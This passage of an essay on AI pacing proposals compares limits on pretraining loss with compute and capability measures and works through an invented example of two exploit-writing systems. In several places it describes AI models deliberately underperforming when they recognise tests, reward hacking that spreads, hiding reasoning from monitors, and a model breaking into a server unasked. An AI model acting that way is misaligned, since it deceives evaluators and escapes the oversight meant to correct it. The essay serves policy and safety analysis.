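This is a good argument about hidden aims, but it applies less to misuse. Testers can find out whether a model can write an exploit by giving it every reason to try, although a model that deliberately underperforms could mislead them. It is also unclear which current systems the definition covers. Leading AI agents first learn to imitate text, then go through reinforcement learning on tasks that may take hours, and it isn't obvious how long a task must be to count as "long-term". A rule about design could also miss a network that developed its own internal search, or a harmless predictor that a user has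 wrapped in a short planning program.

### Pachocki's limit on pretraining loss

On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that developers could compare their models' pretraining loss and use it in shared safety standards. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts unseen text before reinforcement learning and other later training.

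Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The model receives the first three words, and the tester looks up the probability it gave to "chocolate". Repeating this for every token in a text gives

loss = −(the average of ln *p* over all the tokens),

where *p* is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. Perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the loss. A loss of 0.904 is therefore a perplexity of 2.47, which means that the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among about two and a half equally likely tokens.

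OpenAI published the loss of 13 models on code from its own projects that it had kept out of their training. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), a roundup of reactions on the blog Don't Worry About the Vase, reports little difference in loss between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later. Then the loss began to fall quickly. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), an analysis for METR, fitted one line to the models up to February 2026 and another to the later ones. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year on the first line and 0.156 a year on the second, 7.1 times as fast.

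Pachocki believes that surprising new abilities mostly come from better prediction, which other methods then put to use. He expects more "transformative capabilities" when the loss reaches about 0.68 to 0.70, though he doesn't know what they will be. He also expects current auditing methods to become less effective and models to recognise more often when they are being tested. GPT-6.2 Astra has a loss of 0.761, and OpenAI's unreleased November model has a loss of 0.732. If the recent rate continued, the next models would reach 0.70 in about two and a half months and 0.68 in about four.

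Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, quotes OpenAI's proposal for developers to agree on a first limit, "based on perplexity and other measurements". They would commit not to cross it until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. One possible milestone for this is a successor to the monitors that now read a model's written reasoning. Developers would then agree on the next limit.

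Loss can alert developers to abilities nobody has thought to test, and they can measure it before reinforcement learning begins. But a limit on loss would cover only the abilities a model learns by predicting text. Without the "other measurements", developers could still do as much reinforcement learning, and users as much search, as they liked.

Comparing different companies' models by loss per token would also take some care, because companies divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models assign the same probability to a passage, with a total loss of 120 nats. If one company's system divides the passage into 150 tokens and the other's into 200, the first model's loss is 0.80 nats per token and the second's is 0.60. Davidmanheim notes that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, so Anthropic's models would seem closer to a limit than they are. Dividing the total loss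 by the number of characters instead fixes this, and several people at OpenAI quickly agreed that an adjustment was possible.

### Kaplan's reply

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's loss figures and agreed that developers must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight. He called loss "an excellent research tool" but thought it had three drawbacks as the basis for a limit.

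The first is that it misses what reinforcement learning adds. He compared OpenAI's loss figures with scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. 机器之心 gives the numbers:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Anthropic's capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

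The first three models have almost the same loss, but o3 scores 22 points higher than GPT-4o. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 and a lower score. A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed the more capable o3. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet all have a loss of about 0.279, but their scores are 130, 132.9 and 140.5. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) quotes Kaplan's conclusion that loss gives "a lower bound on model capabilities but not an upper bound".

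Other data support his account of those years. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on the index began rising 90% faster in April 2024, during the long period when OpenAI's loss hardly changed. The acceleration roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models.

Anthropic's newer figures support Pachocki's proposal better. 机器之心 reports the loss and score of seven Claude models from June to November 2026, three of them unreleased. Fable 5 has the highest loss, 0.250, and the lowest score, 169.9. The unreleased November model has the lowest loss, 0.225, and the highest score, 186.3. Ranking the models by loss gives the same order as ranking them by score, except that two adjacent models swap places. Loss therefore seems to work well for comparing one company's models when their later training was similar. It fails when the later training changes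 a lot, and a limit on loss would encourage such changes.

The second drawback is that developers could easily make a model's loss look worse. They could change how the last part of pretraining runs, add a second training objective, or use a kind of model that doesn't predict one token at a time. These changes need not harm the finished product, and customers don't pay for low loss. By contrast, to get a worse score on a broad capability index, a company would have to sell a weaker model or lie about what the model can do.

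Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, give an extreme example of how a capable model could have a high loss. A model that never uses the letter Z could be extremely capable, but it would give zero probability to any token with a Z in it, so its loss would be infinite. More subtly, a model could give one token in a thousand a probability of *e*⁻¹⁰⁰ and predict the others normally. Its average loss would rise by about 0.1, which is 70% of the difference between GPT-4o and GPT-6.2 Astra. Auditors could look for such tricks in the training code, or train the model a little further to see whether its loss suddenly improved. Davidmanheim thinks most other plausible measures would be easier to game than loss. On the capability index, a model that recognises a test might deliberately do badly.

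### Would a limit on loss make AI more dangerous?

The third objection in Kaplan's reply is the most directly relevant to safety. If developers can't improve pretraining, they may apply much heavier reinforcement learning to a smaller pretrained model. Anthropic uses thousands of training environments, and a mistake in the reward of even one can teach a model to chase scores. In earlier experiments, learned cheating sometimes spread to unrelated behaviour.

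As evidence, Kaplan gave results from automated audits of four recent Claude models that went through the same later training. 机器之心 reports scores of 3.19 for Haiku 5.5, 3.10 for Sonnet 5.5, 2.79 for Opus 5.5 and 2.67 for Fable 5.2, where a lower score means less misaligned behaviour. The models with stronger pretraining therefore behaved better. Kaplan thinks stronger pretrained models generalise better from alignment training.

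This evidence is weak, as he partly acknowledges. Four models would fall in that order by chance one time in 24. Fable 5.2 was also the most likely to suspect a test, which may be why it behaved better. And the comparison doesn't show what would happen under a limit on loss. To find that out, Anthropic would need to compare a small pretrained model after heavy reinforcement learning with a large one after light reinforcement learning, at the same level of ability.

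Pachocki worries that better pretraining makes models harder to monitor. OpenAI has found that as loss falls, models can do more tasks without writing down their reasoning, and that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is somewhat less readable than before. Claude Mythos 5.1 is better than earlier Claude models at controlling what it writes in its reasoning when asked. Kaplan accepts these findings but expects better pretraining to improve the monitoring models too.

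Kaplan and Pachocki disagree about which kind of learning is more dangerous. Kaplan's position resembles the view of Bengio's group that learning to predict is safer than learning to get results, though Kaplan's models do both. Pachocki would answer that a powerful predictor can hide its reasoning once reinforcement learning has rewarded it for doing so. Neither has measured the two risks in models of equal ability, and a limit on loss would shift developers from one risk to the other before anyone had made that comparison.

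### How much a limit would slow progress

The value of a limit on loss depends partly on how much models can improve without lower loss. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimated this using 19 reasoning models with downloadable weights, released between January 2025 and July 2026. He measured the loss of the pretrained model behind each one, corrected for differences in tokens, and fitted a formula of the form

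index score = *a* − *b* × loss + *c* × release date.

Here *c*, the yearly improvement among models with the same loss, was 6.9 points, compared with 13.3 points a year for the best open models overall. The ratio is 52% (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). Ivanov got much the same result with code, web pages and a mixture of other text. This matters because OpenAI had measured loss only on code, and some people objected that newer models see more code in training.

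If the estimate also holds for the leading closed models, a limit on loss could roughly halve the speed of progress. Epoch AI puts progress at the overall frontier at 16.6 points a year, so a 20-point gain now takes about 14 months. Under the limit it would take about 28 months, or 19 to 41 months at the ends of the interval.

The real slowdown might well be smaller, because Ivanov's models come from a period when developers could improve everything at once. If pretraining were frozen, developers would move researchers and computing power to reinforcement learning and search, and *c* would probably rise. Ivanov says the result may not transfer to closed frontier models, especially under a cap.

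Larsen and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, have a more serious concern. They think today's pretrained models may already be good enough for later training alone to produce a superhuman AI researcher, which could then build smarter AI despite the limit. They also warn of an overhang, a stock of improvements that developers have discovered but haven't used. Researchers would keep finding better methods during a pause in pretraining. If a company then broke the agreement or somebody stole the methods, capabilities could rise very quickly and erase much of the delay.

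They still support the proposal because even a temporary delay gives people more time to work on safety, and later versions of an agreement could close the gaps. They would like it more if it also limited research into better pretraining methods.

Other proposals try not to single out one source of ability. *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?* (Westover and Sheffield, 2026) proposes limiting the total computing power that AI companies spend on making their models more capable. A company could not escape this limit by moving work from pretraining to reinforcement learning. Deciding what counts is difficult because companies would try to relabel their work. Westover and Sheffield would rather count some harmless work by mistake than miss work that speeds up AI, and they note that the simplest rule would count everything an AI company does.

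Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and add a capability score taken after all training, tests of whether a model can evade its monitors, and a measure of how much AI is speeding up AI research. Outside evaluators working inside the companies would check the results on unreleased models. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) similarly thinks that AI's share of the work on new models, and progress in monitoring them, deserve at least as much attention as the usual performance measures.

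Combining a broad score with tests of monitoring makes more sense than using loss alone. A broad score taken after training reflects the gains from reinforcement learning, and also those from search if testers allow enough attempts. But the score can't show whether the model would behave the same way outside a test, so the tests of monitoring are needed as well.

### Two systems with the same dangerous score

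An invented example shows where the mechanism would change an assessment. A developer makes two systems from one pretrained model and tests whether each can write working exploits for 100 pieces of software. The first system had a lot of reinforcement learning. It solves 63 tasks on the first attempt and can't solve the other 37 however often it tries. The second had much less, and each of its attempts has a 1 in 10,000 chance of working on any task. With 10,000 attempts per task and a private copy of the software to test them on, it also solves about 63.

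Limits based on loss would treat the two systems alike because they share a pretrained model, but limits based on compute might not. If pretraining took 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP and the extra reinforcement learning took 4 × 10²⁴, only the first system, which had both, would exceed the EU's threshold of 10²⁵. Yet both systems can give a criminal a working exploit for most of the targets. If an attempt costs 10 cents, each success with the second system costs about $1,000, which many criminals could afford. An assessor who asks only whether a criminal could use the ability should therefore put both systems in the same risk category.

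The scores separate when the conditions change:

| Condition | First system | Second system |
|---|---|---|
| Private copy, up to 10,000 attempts | 63% | 63% |
| One attempt, no checking | 63% | 0.01% |
| At most 100 attempts | 63% | 1% |
| Checker accepts 1 in 1,000 failures | 63% | 9% |
| Live target, each failure has a 1% chance of raising an alarm | 63% | 1% |

In the last row, a success counts only if it comes before any alarm. The misuse assessment therefore depends on whether attackers can get a copy of the target, which is usually possible for common software but may not be for a hospital's particular network.

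The scale of misuse also differs. At the same price per attempt, each success with the first system costs about 16 cents. With $100,000, a criminal could get about 100 exploits from the second system and about 630,000 from the first, if there were enough targets.

The two systems need different precautions against accidents. The second system runs thousands of failed programs for every one that works. If one program in a million would damage something outside the test environment, a task that uses all 10,000 attempts has about a 1% chance of including such a program, so the owner should spend money on isolating the tests. With the first system, there is more reason to worry that it will use the skill when nobody asked it to. If it is told to repair a server but lacks a password, it might break in, while the second system could hardly do this without a long and conspicuous series of failures.

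Whether a system has hidden aims depends mostly on its training. The assessor of the first system should ask what the extra reinforcement learning rewarded, whether the tests used in it had flaws, and whether the model cheated on them. A good record in testing can't replace these answers, for the reason Cohen and colleagues gave. The second system had fewer chances to learn bad habits because its training was shorter, but it still needs checking because selection can make a rare harmful output more common.

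Controlling access works much better against search than against understanding. A company that offers both systems online could limit each customer to 100 attempts per target, which would cut the second system's success rate to 1% and leave the first system's unchanged. Customers could get around the limit by opening many accounts, but that takes effort and leaves traces. If someone steals the weights, the limit no longer applies, and the second system is limited only by the cost of its attempts.

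Monitoring is also more likely to catch the second system, for a similar reason. If a monitor flags one attempt in a thousand, and its mistakes are independent, it will almost certainly flag at least one of 10,000 attempts, but it will miss a single attempt 99.9% of the time. In practice the attempts resemble one another, so a monitor that misses the first may miss many more. The monitor may still catch the first system by its written reasoning, if the task is hard enough to require any.

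An assessment of the second system also needs an expiry date, because the developer could train the model on its own successful exploits and make it much more like the first system. The score on the 100 tasks might not change, but limits on attempts would no longer protect anyone.
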